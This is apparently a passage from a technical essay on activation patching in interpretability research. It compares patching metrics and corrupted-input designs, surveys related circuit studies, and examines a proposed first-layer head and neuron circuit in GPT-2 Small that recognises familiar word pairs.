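| Related word | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
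| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Here 8.10 means head 10 of layer 8, counting from zero.

The detection rule avoids judging plots by eye, but a head can stand out enough to pass it without mattering much. If the effects of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads were normally distributed noise, about seven would still pass the threshold. A few very large effects would also raise the standard deviation and keep moderate ones from passing. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the heads detected in this experiment, because they all belong to the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* had worked out by hand.

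Head 0.10 helps on normal prompts, because it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition. Oddly, after noise was added, it appeared harmful on two of the three metrics. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared.

Noise also made later heads behave abnormally. The name movers, which copy the answer to the output, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58 on intact prompts. Word replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names. Noise split the weight between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the heads that direct the name movers recovered a fraction of 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative but recommend word replacement wherever a suitable word exists.

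The choice of which words to replace also matters. With random names in place of the first "John" and "Mary" and the second "John" unchanged, logit difference detected all three name movers, two of which had gone undetected in every row of the table above. But the heads that direct the name movers, which the table does include, went undetected.

### How the metrics disagreed

In the table, the probability metric misses head 11.10 after word replacement. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, and the threshold for a harmful head was −0.027. After noise, the probability was still 0.13, which left room for harmful heads to show an effect. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the metric found neither harmful head, though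 logit difference could still detect them.

Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In GPT-2 XL, with word replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. These two ratios would lead a researcher to quite different conclusions about where the model retrieves the fact.

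KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are over the whole vocabulary. It detects harmful components, but it also counts every change unrelated to the task. Logit difference excludes unrelated changes that shift both logits equally. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount doesn't change the difference between "Mary" and "John".

Logit difference can also give a false positive, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. A patch that merely damages the model pushes its output towards uniform and lowers the logit of the wrong answer. Suppose the metric is 4 in the familiar run and −4 in the novel run. A patch that destroys all information about both answers brings the metric to 0, which counts as 50% recovery, so the experimenter should also look at the two logits separately.

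### What later work on circuits has added

Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later research has mostly evaluated circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together reproduce a behaviour. In *MIB*, the benchmark on which Brunello and colleagues tested their path method, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that both the counterfactual input and the metric define the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment addresses how the model prefers the right name to a random one, a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

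They score a circuit C, with everything outside it set to counterfactual values, by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. This has the form of the recovered fraction, but researchers put its zero in different places. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation, sets it at the run in which only the MLP activations come from the corrupted prompt. Equal fractions from two papers can therefore stand for unequal effects.

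A circuit that leaves out harmful components can score above 1, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. The circuit performance ratio is the area under f across circuit sizes, and is higher when the circuit includes components that raise performance. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1, and is lower when the circuit matches the model more closely, including its harmful components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopted both. If f were 1.5 at every size, the ratio would be 1.5, which looks excellent, but the distance would be 0.5, which shows that the circuit doesn't match the model. For familiar pairs, only the distance can improve when the circuit includes a component that suppresses the response to familiarity.

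The benchmark also compared counterfactual activations with mean activations. For a fast approximation to edge patching on the indirect object task, the distance in GPT-2 Small was 0.03 with counterfactuals and 0.29 with means. In Qwen2.5 the distances were closer, at 0.15 and 0.18. Brunello and colleagues found the same contrast between models. In GPT-2 Small, the distance was 0.02 when they replaced paths with counterfactual values and 0.28 when they removed the paths. In Qwen2.5, the two methods did about equally well.

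Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons favour counterfactuals, because the evaluation also uses them. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check which edges a method found. In that model, mean activations scored slightly higher than counterfactuals, 0.78 against 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The case for counterfactual inputs therefore rests more on letting researchers ask a precise question than on proof that they find the true circuit more often.

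In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that a component's patching score is a random variable because it depends on which pair of inputs the experimenter drew. They found that even exact scores varied widely across prompts, and that approximation and circuit selection increased the variability. They recommend the bootstrap, which involves drawing new datasets from the original with replacement, repeating the analysis on each, and reporting how much the results overlap. They used 100 such datasets in their own experiments.

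*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of this variation to sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by template, and the two groups had almost no edges in common. An experimenter who places word pairs in sentences should therefore use several sentences and report the results for each separately, since an average might describe a circuit that the model never uses.

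Wu and colleagues also explain why some individual prompts give absurd scores. One prompt had an error of about 20, where 0 is perfect, mainly because the denominator was near zero. A near-zero denominator can also inflate the recovered fraction, and averaging the fractions over word pairs does not fix this. For example, the gap between the unpatched runs might be 4 for one word pair, of which a patch restores 3, and 0.1 for another, where the patch moves the metric by 0.3. The two fractions are 0.75 and 3, with a mean of 1.88. Dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 3.3 / 4.1 = 0.80, which describes the patch far better.

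The newer evidence on KL divergence is mixed. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) used a directional version, which is the patched output's divergence from the recipient output minus its divergence from the donor output. This shows whether the output moved towards the donor, not just whether it moved. The directional version performed much like logit difference, which the paper kept as its main metric.

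### Ways to break a familiar pair

For "Social Security", an experimenter can produce the unfamiliar counterpart in at least seven ways.

| Change | What stays the same | What changes besides familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| First token: "Hot Security" | The second token | The first word and all it implies |
| Second token: "Social Harbor" | The first token | Everything the model computes from the current token alone |
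| Both tokens: "Hot Harbor" | Length and position | Both words |
| Order: "Security Social" | The set of words | The current token, the position of each word and usually the grammar |
| Recombined pairs: "Social estate", "real Security" | How often each token occurs in each condition | The word that differs within any single comparison |
| Noise on "Social" | The second token and the length | Whether the first input is a token at all |
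| Mean activation in one component | The prompt and all earlier computation | Everything specific to this input in that component |

The constructed model shows what this does to the results. The donor is always (a,b), and the entries are recovered fractions.

| Patched component | First token changed: (c,b) | Second token changed: (a,d) | Both changed: (x,y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, the carrier | 100% | 0% | 37.5% |
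| D, the detector | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
| U, the user | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| B, which responds to a alone | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Embedding of the second token | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Changing only the second token removes both B and the carrier from the results, because each has the same value in both runs. In a real model, many components that respond to the second token alone would also appear important. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using two sets of prompts for their imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit, one that replaces "Nobel" and one that replaces "Peace". In the constructed model, only D and U have an effect under both changes, so using both quickly narrows the search to components that depend on the combination.

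In the constructed model, reversing the order of the tokens gives the same result as changing both, because the model's formulas tie each letter to a position. Reversing the order is worse in English, since "Security Social" is ungrammatical as well as unfamiliar.

Recombined pairs are the best basis for a full experiment. If the familiar pairs are "Social Security" and "real estate", the novel pairs are "Social estate" and "real Security", so a component that responds to "Security", or to common words in general, has the same average activation in both conditions. The same four pairs also supply the interaction contrast. However, the words are balanced only on average, and patching "Social Security" into "real Security" still changes a word.

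One of these pairs is capitalised and the other is not, so both novel pairs mix upper and lower case. "Supreme Court" would be a better partner for "Social Security", giving "Social Court" and "Supreme Security". If the tokens are fragments of words, the experimenter must also check whether the tokeniser would split the new string into those same fragments (canonicity).

A mean activation depends on which inputs are averaged. Over the four inputs of the constructed model, the mean output of H is (0.5, 0.5). Inserting it into the (a,b) run halves D and lowers the metric from 4 to 2. The mean of D is also 0.5, because half of the pairs are familiar, so the replacement still contains half of the familiarity signal. Averaging over many novel pairs that end in the same second token would work better, because it keeps what the model computes from "Security" and reduces the influence of any particular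 first word.

### Does noise suit a question about familiarity?

Noise seems a poor choice here because it makes the token itself unfamiliar. The recipient run has to be unfamiliar, but only in how it pairs tokens, as in "Hot Security", which combines two ordinary tokens in an unfamiliar way. A component that responds to any strange input would react to the noise and look like a detector of familiar pairs. The broken attention of head 0.10 in Zhang and Nanda's experiment shows that such side effects do occur.

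Noise may also leave the pair partly familiar. As a simplified calculation, suppose an embedding has d independent coordinates with standard deviation σ, and the noise has standard deviation 3σ. The dot product of the embedding with itself is about dσ², and the noise changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 3√d σ². The original dot product is √d / 3 times this standard deviation, or about 13 times for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 coordinates. A component that detects "Social" by a dot product with its embedding would therefore still detect it easily.

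The noise has made the vector √10 (about 3.2) times as long, so after layer normalisation rescales it, the part that identifies "Social" reaches the first attention layer at about a third of its normal strength. Whether this is enough for recognition depends on the model. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a model can still give the correct completion when the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used.

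The objection therefore holds, but for a more specific reason than its usual wording suggests. An experimenter who has to use noise, perhaps because no replacement has the right number of tokens, can test for the problem by adding the same noise to an already unfamiliar pair. If a component changes as much as it does for a familiar pair, its response has little to do with the loss of familiarity.

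### Matching the prompts

Familiar pairs differ from random pairs in more than familiarity, and each difference gives a component another way to separate the two groups.

Token frequency is the easiest to control. Recombining the words of familiar pairs matches it exactly. If the novel pairs use new words, the experimenter can choose a replacement of similar corpus frequency for each position. Matching only the combined frequency of the two words is not enough, because a rare first word and a common second word could then count as a match for two words of middling frequency.

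Length means the number of tokens, not letters. If "Social" is one token and its replacement is two, "Security" moves one position to the right and the patch puts an activation in the wrong place. The rest of the sentence should be identical in both prompts for the same reason.

Part of speech matters because a component that detects only whether an adjective precedes a noun would distinguish "Social Security" from "Social of", even if it had no information about specific phrases. It would not distinguish "Social Security" from "Social Harbor", which is also an adjective followed by a noun. Recombination avoids this problem only if the original pairs have the same grammatical structure, as two adjective-noun pairs do.

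Plausibility is the hardest to match. "Hot Security" is rare and makes little sense, so the model may respond to the meaning. A better design has three groups: familiar pairs, novel pairs that make sense, such as "harbor museum", and novel pairs that do not, such as "purple museum". A familiarity detector should separate the first group from the other two. A component that groups the first two is responding to plausibility. Human ratings are the safest way to sort the novel pairs. A second language model could rate them with less effort, but its scores would depend partly on how often it had seen each pair, which is the property under study.

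### Establishing that a pair is novel

The experimenter needs to know which pairs the model has learned. The most direct evidence is how often each pair appears in the training data. Researchers can count this for Pythia because EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text. They should count the exact token sequence, including spaces and capitals.

A raw count favours pairs of common words. "Of the" occurs extremely often, but mainly because "of" and "the" do. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

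PMI = log₂( count(pair) × N / (count(first) × count(second)) )

where N is the number of tokens in the corpus. With invented figures, let a corpus of 1 billion tokens contain "Social" 100,000 times, "Security" 50,000 times and the pair 20,000 times. Chance would produce the pair about 5 times, so it occurs 4,000 times as often as expected, and the PMI is about 12. For two words that each occur 1,000 times, chance would produce the pair 0.001 times. A count of zero then says little about whether the words avoid each other, but it does establish that the model never saw them together. The sensible procedure is to require both a high count and a high PMI for familiar pairs, require a count of zero or nearly zero for novel pairs, and drop everything in between.

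OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so researchers can't check it directly for a token pair. They can use OpenWebText, an independent reconstruction, as a proxy. It can reliably show that a pair is common, but not that a pair is absent from the original text. If the two corpora were independent samples of equal size, a pair that occurs three times on average would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of being missing from the proxy. This matters little if the aim is to exclude pairs that the model has learned as units, since a few occurrences in billions of tokens would rarely be enough for it to learn one. It matters more for a claim that the model has never seen a pair.

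A small model may fail to learn a pair that it saw hundreds of times, so a behavioural test measures learning more directly than counts, which measure exposure. One such test compares the probability of "Security" after "Social" with its average probability after other words. This measures prediction rather than recognition, so a better test applies the interaction contrast to the model's output after four recombined pairs.

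Choosing pairs by a behavioural test can be circular. If researchers keep only the pairs on which the model's output differs strongly, and then use that same output to measure the effect of patching, their selection produces the large gap between the unpatched runs. They can limit this by using counts to label pairs as familiar or unfamiliar, confirming the labels with the model's behaviour on one set of sentences, and running the patches on another.

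### Where to take the reading

So far the metric has been an output of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it can also be an internal value, such as a neuron's activation or the projection onto a probe. The candidate internal values for familiar pairs differ mainly in how late in the computation they occur.

| Metric | What it measures | Which components it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
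| A neuron's pre-activation | The neuron's total input before its nonlinearity | Those that feed this neuron | It may add up evidence about each token separately |
| A probe or feature reading | The strength of one learned direction in one layer | Those before that layer | Later layers may ignore the direction |
| Similarity to a reference representation | The angle between the patched vector and a stored one, for example from a synonym | Those before that layer | Content can dominate the similarity |
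| Loss on a fixed continuation | How badly the model predicts the same later text | All that affect the output | Many unrelated changes alter the loss |
| Logit difference | The model's preference between two next tokens | All that affect these two logits differently | The two tokens usually belong to one particular pair |
| A yes-or-no answer | The model's reply when asked whether the phrase is familiar | Those that push the answer across a threshold | It ignores partial effects and requires the model to follow the question |

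A metric read early in the model can't reveal the later components that use the measured value, because a patch cannot change what the model has already computed. In the constructed model, with the output of D as the metric, patching H or D from (a,b) into (c,b) recovers 100%, while patching U or B recovers 0%. Similarly, if the metric is the activation of a neuron in layer 3, every component in layer 8 scores zero, however much it depends on that neuron.

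The output metric m has the opposite problem because all four components affect it. It combines the effects of the detector and the user with the content that B contributes. This is hard to avoid with real phrases, because a metric such as the logit of "Administration" minus the logit of "guard" depends on what the model has learned about Social Security in particular. Patching from an unrelated familiar pair helps separate the general signal from this content, as it did for D and U.

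The pre-activation can show the effect of a patch when the activation doesn't. In the recipient (x,y), both tokens differ from the donor's. Patching H raises the pre-activation of the neuron for (a,b) from −1 to 0, halfway to its donor value of 1. Patching the embedding of the second token supplies the other half. The activation stays at 0 after either patch alone, so only the pre-activation shows that both are inputs to this AND gate.

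When loss is the metric, a test of recognition should count only the tokens after the pair, because the loss at the first altered token measures how well the model predicted that token. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits shows partial effects that are too small to change the answer.

A practical order is to start with an output metric, find the components that affect it, and then use the reading of a suspected detector as the metric to trace the detector's inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for every patch, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. They also advise searching with similar prompts and confirming results on a broad range of prompts.

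### Control patches

A patch can change the output only because it disturbs the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore recommends combining patching with controls that insert unrelated states and with tests on families of prompts not used in the search.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) compares an unrelated donor with donors from the same prompt. Akarlar had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete the same prompts repeatedly and kept those that produced both true and false answers. He then copied the residual stream at one layer from a correct run into a run that was heading for a false answer. When the correct run came from the same prompt, 33.3% of 24 trials became correct, compared with 12.5% when it came from a different prompt. Patching from another false run of the same prompt also gave 12.5%, and sampling again without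 a patch gave 10.4%.

The pattern is encouraging, but there are too few trials to settle much. The comparison between the matched and the unrelated donor had a p-value of 0.056. The main result also varies between analyses in the paper. The success rate for what appears to be the same single patch at layer 20 is 33.3% in the table of controls, 29.2% in a comparison of steps and 12.5% in a comparison of patch durations. With 24 trials, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

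For word pairs, the unrelated donor should be another novel pair. If copying a head's output from "Wet Security" into "Hot Security" moves the metric as much as copying it from "Social Security", the head is not restoring familiarity. Adding an unrelated familiar donor, such as "Supreme Court", makes it possible to tell whether an effect comes from general disturbance, content or a shared familiarity signal.

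A random vector tests whether the size of the change explains the effect. The experimenter takes the difference between the donor and the recipient activation, draws a random vector, scales it to the same norm (length) and adds it to the recipient activation. The random vector should match the norm of the difference, not that of the whole activation. If the two activations each have norm 10 and differ by a vector of norm 2, replacing the recipient activation with a random vector of norm 10 would typically move it by about 14. That is seven times as far as the real patch moves it, so any damage would not show the effect of a change as small as the real one.

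Even a correctly scaled random vector is a lenient control. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, it typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction, so it usually has little effect on what later components read. A stricter control is the difference between two novel runs, such as "Wet Security" and "Hot Security", scaled to the same norm. This vector lies in directions that the model uses to distinguish real words, but contains no change from novel to familiar.

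## Known word pairs in GPT-2 Small: one head and one neuron

*Enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and a later version of the same analysis propose that GPT-2 Small recognises familiar word pairs using one attention head and one neuron in the first layer, which can separate many familiar pairs from novel ones. The author inspected weights and activations but did not patch anything, so the account still lacks a causal test.

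### Finding the neuron

Earlier researchers had used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's activations into many individual features, and found features that activate on the last token of a name the model knows. The author wanted to find out how a model computes such a signal. The search began with ten phrases, which the author sorted by judgement rather than by counts from a corpus:

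- familiar: "George Bush", "hot dog", "Social Security", "real estate", "Air Force"
- novel: "Shark car", "Hot cat", "Arctic vine", "Time swing", "Bottle Loop"

The author searched with three phrases from each group and held out the other two. The search kept any neuron whose activation was above 0 on all the familiar phrases and below 0.05 on all the novel ones. In the first layer, only neuron 2946 (written 0.2946) passed. Its activation is typically about 2.0 on familiar pairs and close to zero on novel ones. The author describes it in the original post as one of several neurons that behave this way and notes that it misses some familiar pairs.

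A neuron this early can respond to a pair because GPT-2, unlike Pythia, runs each layer's attention before its MLP.

The selection alone is weak evidence. If each of the first layer's 3,072 neurons responded at random to a fifth of all phrases, the chance that a given neuron fired on five phrases but not on five others would be 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 1 in 9,500. Roughly one search in four would then find such a neuron by chance. With only the six search phrases, about 13 neurons would pass. The author's description of the rule covers all the phrases, so it is unclear what the four held-out ones tested. The author relied mainly on a different check, reasoning that if the neuron recognises familiar pairs, its inputs should reveal pairs that were not used in the search.

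The two groups of phrases also differ in ways other than familiarity. They share no tokens, so a neuron that responds to "Security", "estate" and "Force" after any word could appear to detect familiar pairs. Testing recombined pairs such as "Social estate" would reveal this. Three of the familiar phrases also concern American government, and this neuron activates somewhat more on American topics, according to Neuronpedia, a public site that lists the text on which each neuron activates.

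### The proposed algorithm

To find out what drives the neuron, the author sorted the 12 heads of the first layer by where they usually attend. Heads 3, 4 and 7 are local heads, which attend mainly to the last few tokens. Heads 1 and 5 are duplicate-token heads, which attend to copies of the current token, so their output depends only on that token and on positions. The author counted them with the current token's embedding and ignored the other seven heads, which attend mostly to distant tokens.

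Head 7 made the largest difference among the local heads. It raised the neuron's pre-activation on familiar pairs and lowered it on novel ones. The head put nearly all of its attention weight on the previous token for a familiar pair, but spread it over about five tokens for a novel pair.

The author concluded that the neuron combines three checks:

1. The current token often ends familiar pairs. This information comes from its embedding.
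2. The current token matches the previous one. If so, head 7 attends sharply to the previous token, and otherwise its attention is diffuse.
3. The previous token often begins familiar pairs. If so, head 7 adds a large amount to the pre-activation when it attends there.

Written as a sum, this is

pre-activation = s(current token) + Σⱼ αⱼ · c(tokenⱼ)

Here s combines the neuron's bias with the contributions of the embedding and the two duplicate-token heads. The weight αⱼ is head 7's attention to position j, and c is the amount the token there would add if it received all the head's attention. The formula leaves out the other heads and treats the rescaling in layer normalisation as constant.

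As an example with invented numbers, let s be −0.5 for "Security", and let c be 3 for "Social", 2 for "Hot" and −1 for every other token in the sentence. On "Social Security", head 7 gives "Social" a weight of 0.9 and the other tokens 0.1 in total, so the pre-activation is −0.5 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.1. On "Hot Security", it gives "Hot" 0.2 and the other tokens 0.8, so the pre-activation is −0.5 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.9. Most of the difference comes from the attention weights, because the pre-activation on "Hot Security" would have been 1.2 if head 7 had given "Hot" a weight of 0.9.

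The same arithmetic predicts two kinds of error. If every token that head 7 attended to were a common first half with c = 2, even diffuse attention would add 2 and bring the pre-activation to 1.5. The author expects this to be rare, since ordinary text has many articles and prepositions, for which c is negative. The second error is a false match. Head 7's queries and keys have 64 dimensions, while GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. A matrix of such low rank can't score them all correctly, so some novel pairs should match by accident.

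### Pairs recovered from the weights

The author tested the algorithm by computing from the weights which pairs would satisfy it. For each possible second token, the original search kept the first tokens whose attention score in head 7 was about 4 above average and higher than the second token's score with itself. This left about 1 million pairs. The author then estimated how much head 7 and the second token would contribute to neuron 2946 if head 7 attended only to the first token, and kept the pairs whose estimate was above a threshold. A later version of the search took less than a second on one small data-centre GPU.

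The resulting lists contain many real pairs, such as "Tom Brady", "stock market" and "Industrial Revolution", but also false ones, such as "Pope Anna", "Magic Tesla" and "liquid fortune". The author thought at least half of the pairs in the original list were real. Random draws would find a real pair only about once in 2,500 attempts, even if GPT-2 had learned a million pairs. The neuron's weights contribute to this result, because the author found too much nonsense among the pairs selected by head 7 alone.

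Some apparent errors are less serious than they look because they are parts of real names or phrases. "Robert Down" and "Jason Der" are the beginnings of "Robert Downey" and "Jason Derulo", cut off where the tokeniser splits the surname. "Salt City", "Call Duty" and "Ghost Shell" are real phrases with the middle missing. These phrases suggest that head 7 matches tokens that often occur a few positions apart as well as adjacent ones, as one might expect from a head that attends over about five tokens.

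Other errors point to a real weakness. The original list contains nine pairs that begin with "Serge", including "Serge Johnson", "Serge Bryant" and "Serge balls", so this token evidently passes the filters without a specific match. A famous surname also tends to appear with about five different first names. The suggested reason is that first names have a high c because they begin so many familiar pairs. Distinguishing the names is then left to head 7, which does this badly because of its low rank.

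The lists show that the weights of head 7 and neuron 2946 contain information about familiar pairs. They don't show that later layers use the neuron's output, or that these two components matter more than others with similar weights. Without a count of the familiar pairs the filters missed, it is also hard to say how much of the model's recognition the circuit could explain.

A commenter on the post liked that the method needs no dataset, but asked whether a simpler one would work as well, such as choosing a random first token, letting the model predict the second, and perhaps keeping the pairs with low loss. The author replied that training a probe for familiarity and running it on all 2.5 billion pairs would also be simple. Analysing the circuit is much faster because it avoids running the model, but the author conceded that speed is the only difference.

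The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The probe would need a separate run for each pair, but the commenter's method would need only one for each first token, because that run gives the probabilities of every possible second token. So 50,257 very short runs would cover all the pairs. A better defence is that the commenter's method measures prediction, while neuron 2946 is supposed to recognise a pair after the model has read it. Comparing the two lists of pairs would show how far prediction and recognition overlap, but the author did not report such a comparison.

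### A check from the attention weights

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the same attention layer without running the model. Detokenization is the process by which early layers are thought to merge tokens into representations of whole words and phrases. The researchers split each attention score into six terms, which depend on the two tokens, their positions, or both. One term measures only how well the current token matches an earlier one.

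For every possible second token, they used this term to rank all 50,257 first tokens and compared the ranking with how often each pair occurs in OpenWebText. They summarised the agreement as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Head in the first layer | AUROC for frequent pairs | Role in the LessWrong analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | Local, main candidate |
| 11 | 0.81 | Ignored |
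| 6 | 0.79 | Ignored |
| 0 | 0.73 | Ignored |
| 4 | 0.69 | Local |
| 3 | 0.63 | Local |
| 10 | 0.62 | Ignored |
| 2 | 0.55 | Ignored |
| 8 | 0.44 | Ignored |
| 1 | 0.40 | Duplicate-token |
| 9 | 0.40 | Ignored |
| 5 | 0.29 | Duplicate-token |

Head 7 comes first, although Kamoda and colleagues found it without using neuron 2946 or a list of familiar phrases. When the current token is "iens", its two best matches are the first halves of "sapiens" and "Aliens". On real text, the head also attends mostly to nearby tokens. For head 1, the best match is usually a copy of the current token, as the LessWrong analysis assumed.

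However, heads 11, 6 and 0 rank above two of the three heads that the author kept. A head that attends mostly to distant tokens could still be relevant, because a strong match could draw its attention to the previous token. The AUROC can't show whether these heads are relevant, since it excludes the effect of position and doesn't measure what a head writes.

Another result complicates the proposed algorithm. One of the six terms gives each earlier token a fixed advantage or disadvantage, whatever the current token is. In head 7, this term has a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the head favours rare tokens. If the head gives articles and prepositions little weight, they can't do much to lower the pre-activation on novel pairs. Their effect might still be large enough, but it has to be measured.

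A token that is already a complete word often does not need to be combined with its neighbour, so something should switch off the attention to nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues did not find out how or where this happens.

### Other accounts of how early layers combine tokens

The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia seem to work differently from neuron 2946. They identify specific pairs, but only in combination, whereas neuron 2946 is supposed to give a general signal of familiarity. Gurnee and colleagues argue that so many pairs can share the same neurons because only one two-token sequence can end at any given token. In an idealised model of this sharing, neurons need large input weights and large negative biases. This combination is far more common in the early layers of the Pythia models than in later ones.

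Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a strong version of the idea, which they called single-step detokenization, by studying how a language model gets from an athlete's name to a sport. At the surname's position, five MLP layers (2 to 6) received the sum of a first name and a surname and produced the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names. If the hypothesis is right, individual neurons in these layers compute an AND such as ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), the same formula as the detector in the constructed model, and each neuron then outputs all the facts the model has stored about the person.

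The evidence went against the idea that the neurons work directly from the two tokens. Such neurons wouldn't need input from other MLP layers, yet cutting the connections between the layers clearly lowered performance. Each neuron should also have mattered equally for every fact about the same person. But when the researchers removed neurons one at a time, the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan were nearly uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers are both years.

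Their third test used a version of the interaction contrast. For the neurons that most directly affected the answer, they measured how much of the contrast arose at the neuron's own nonlinearity and how much was already present in its pre-activation. If a neuron computes the AND itself, 100% of the contrast should arise at its nonlinearity. The median was about 23%, so earlier layers had already combined many of the names. The researchers warn that this experiment involved many subjective choices, though they found the result robust to them.

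Hash and lookup, their alternative, divides the work into two stages. Early layers turn each combination of tokens into a nearly unique code (the hash), and later layers retrieve facts from it. The first stage is useful because adding tokens creates unwanted similarities. A neuron that simply adds up evidence from first names and surnames has an interaction contrast of zero, so if it fires on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan:

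f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Most MLP layers went 60 to 70% of the way to completely breaking this equality. But pure hashing should treat familiar and novel names alike, and the model did not. When the researchers recombined the athletes' first names and surnames to produce unknown names, MLP outputs were larger for the real names as early as layer 1. That layer also seemed to help later heads detect whether a name belonged to an athlete, but not which sport the athlete played. The researchers rejected the strong forms of both hypotheses and considered a weaker version of hash and lookup possible, though very hard to falsify.

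The equation also explains why head 7 would be useful. If the attention weights were fixed, the pre-activation of neuron 2946 would obey the equation too, and the neuron could not fire on both "Social Security" and "real estate" without also firing on "Social estate" or "real Security". Under the proposed algorithm, head 7 avoids this by changing its attention weights when the tokens match, so the head detects the pair and neuron 2946 combines the head's output with other evidence. If the attention barely changed, the neuron's own nonlinearity would have to detect the pair, as in single-step detokenization.

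### The missing patching test

No published study appears to have patched activations between familiar and novel pairs of whole words in GPT-2 Small. The closest study is *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), which patched the whole residual stream between two contexts of an ambiguous word. In GPT-2 Small, patches in later layers made the predictions more similar to those in the donor context. Since a late residual stream contains nearly everything that determines the output, this result can't identify a particular head or neuron.

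A direct test would patch from "Social Security" into "Hot Security", with each pair in the middle of the same sentence, and measure the pre-activation of neuron 2946 at "Security". The middle is safer than the start because Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's first position has unusual embeddings, which can attract attention regardless of the token.

Only the 12 heads of the first layer can change this metric, because "Security" has the same embedding in both runs. If the experimenter also keeps the rescaling in layer normalisation fixed, the pre-activation is a sum of the heads' contributions, and the 12 recovered fractions add up to 100%. Patching whole heads would therefore give the same result as subtracting each head's contribution in one run from its contribution in the other, so the lack of patching matters less than one might expect. The more serious gaps are that the analysis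 omits seven heads, does not separate attention from values, and does not measure the neuron's downstream effects.

The experimenter separates the two parts of head 7 by patching its complete output, then only its attention pattern, then only its values. With the invented numbers above, the results would be as follows.

| What comes from "Social Security" | Weight on the previous token | c of that token | Pre-activation | Recovered fraction |
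|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 2 | −0.9 | 0% |
| Attention pattern | 0.9 | 2 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Values | 0.2 | 3 | −0.7 | 7% |
| Complete output | 0.9 | 3 | 2.1 | 100% |

The remaining 23% appears only when both parts change together, since sharper attention has a larger effect on a token with a larger c.

A result like this would support the proposed algorithm. If the values restored most of the difference instead, as they do for split words in Llama 2, the neuron would be responding mainly to the identity of the first word, and head 7 would look more like a carrier. Testing recombined pairs would then show whether the neuron also fires on "Social estate". If head 11 or head 6 restored more of the difference than head 7 did, the author's sorting would have missed an important part of the circuit.

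The third check in the algorithm needs a separate patch. The recipient is "the Security", and patching in the donor's attention pattern makes head 7 attend sharply to "the". The neuron should stay inactive, because "the" rarely begins a familiar pair. If it fires anyway, sharp attention alone is enough to activate it.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models follow rules given by examples, suggests another control. It counted an effect only if patching the suspected heads did better than patching an equal number of randomly chosen ones. For a single head in a layer of 12, the experimenter can patch each of the other 11 in turn for comparison.

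The next step is to denoise the neuron and measure the change in the logits, to look for later components that use it. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) splits such an effect into direct and indirect parts for a neuron in Pythia 70M that detects German text. The paper measures the neuron's direct effect on the output by fixing it at its average activation on English text while restoring all later components to their normal values. It measures the indirect effect by leaving the neuron normal and giving the later components the values they took when the neuron was fixed.

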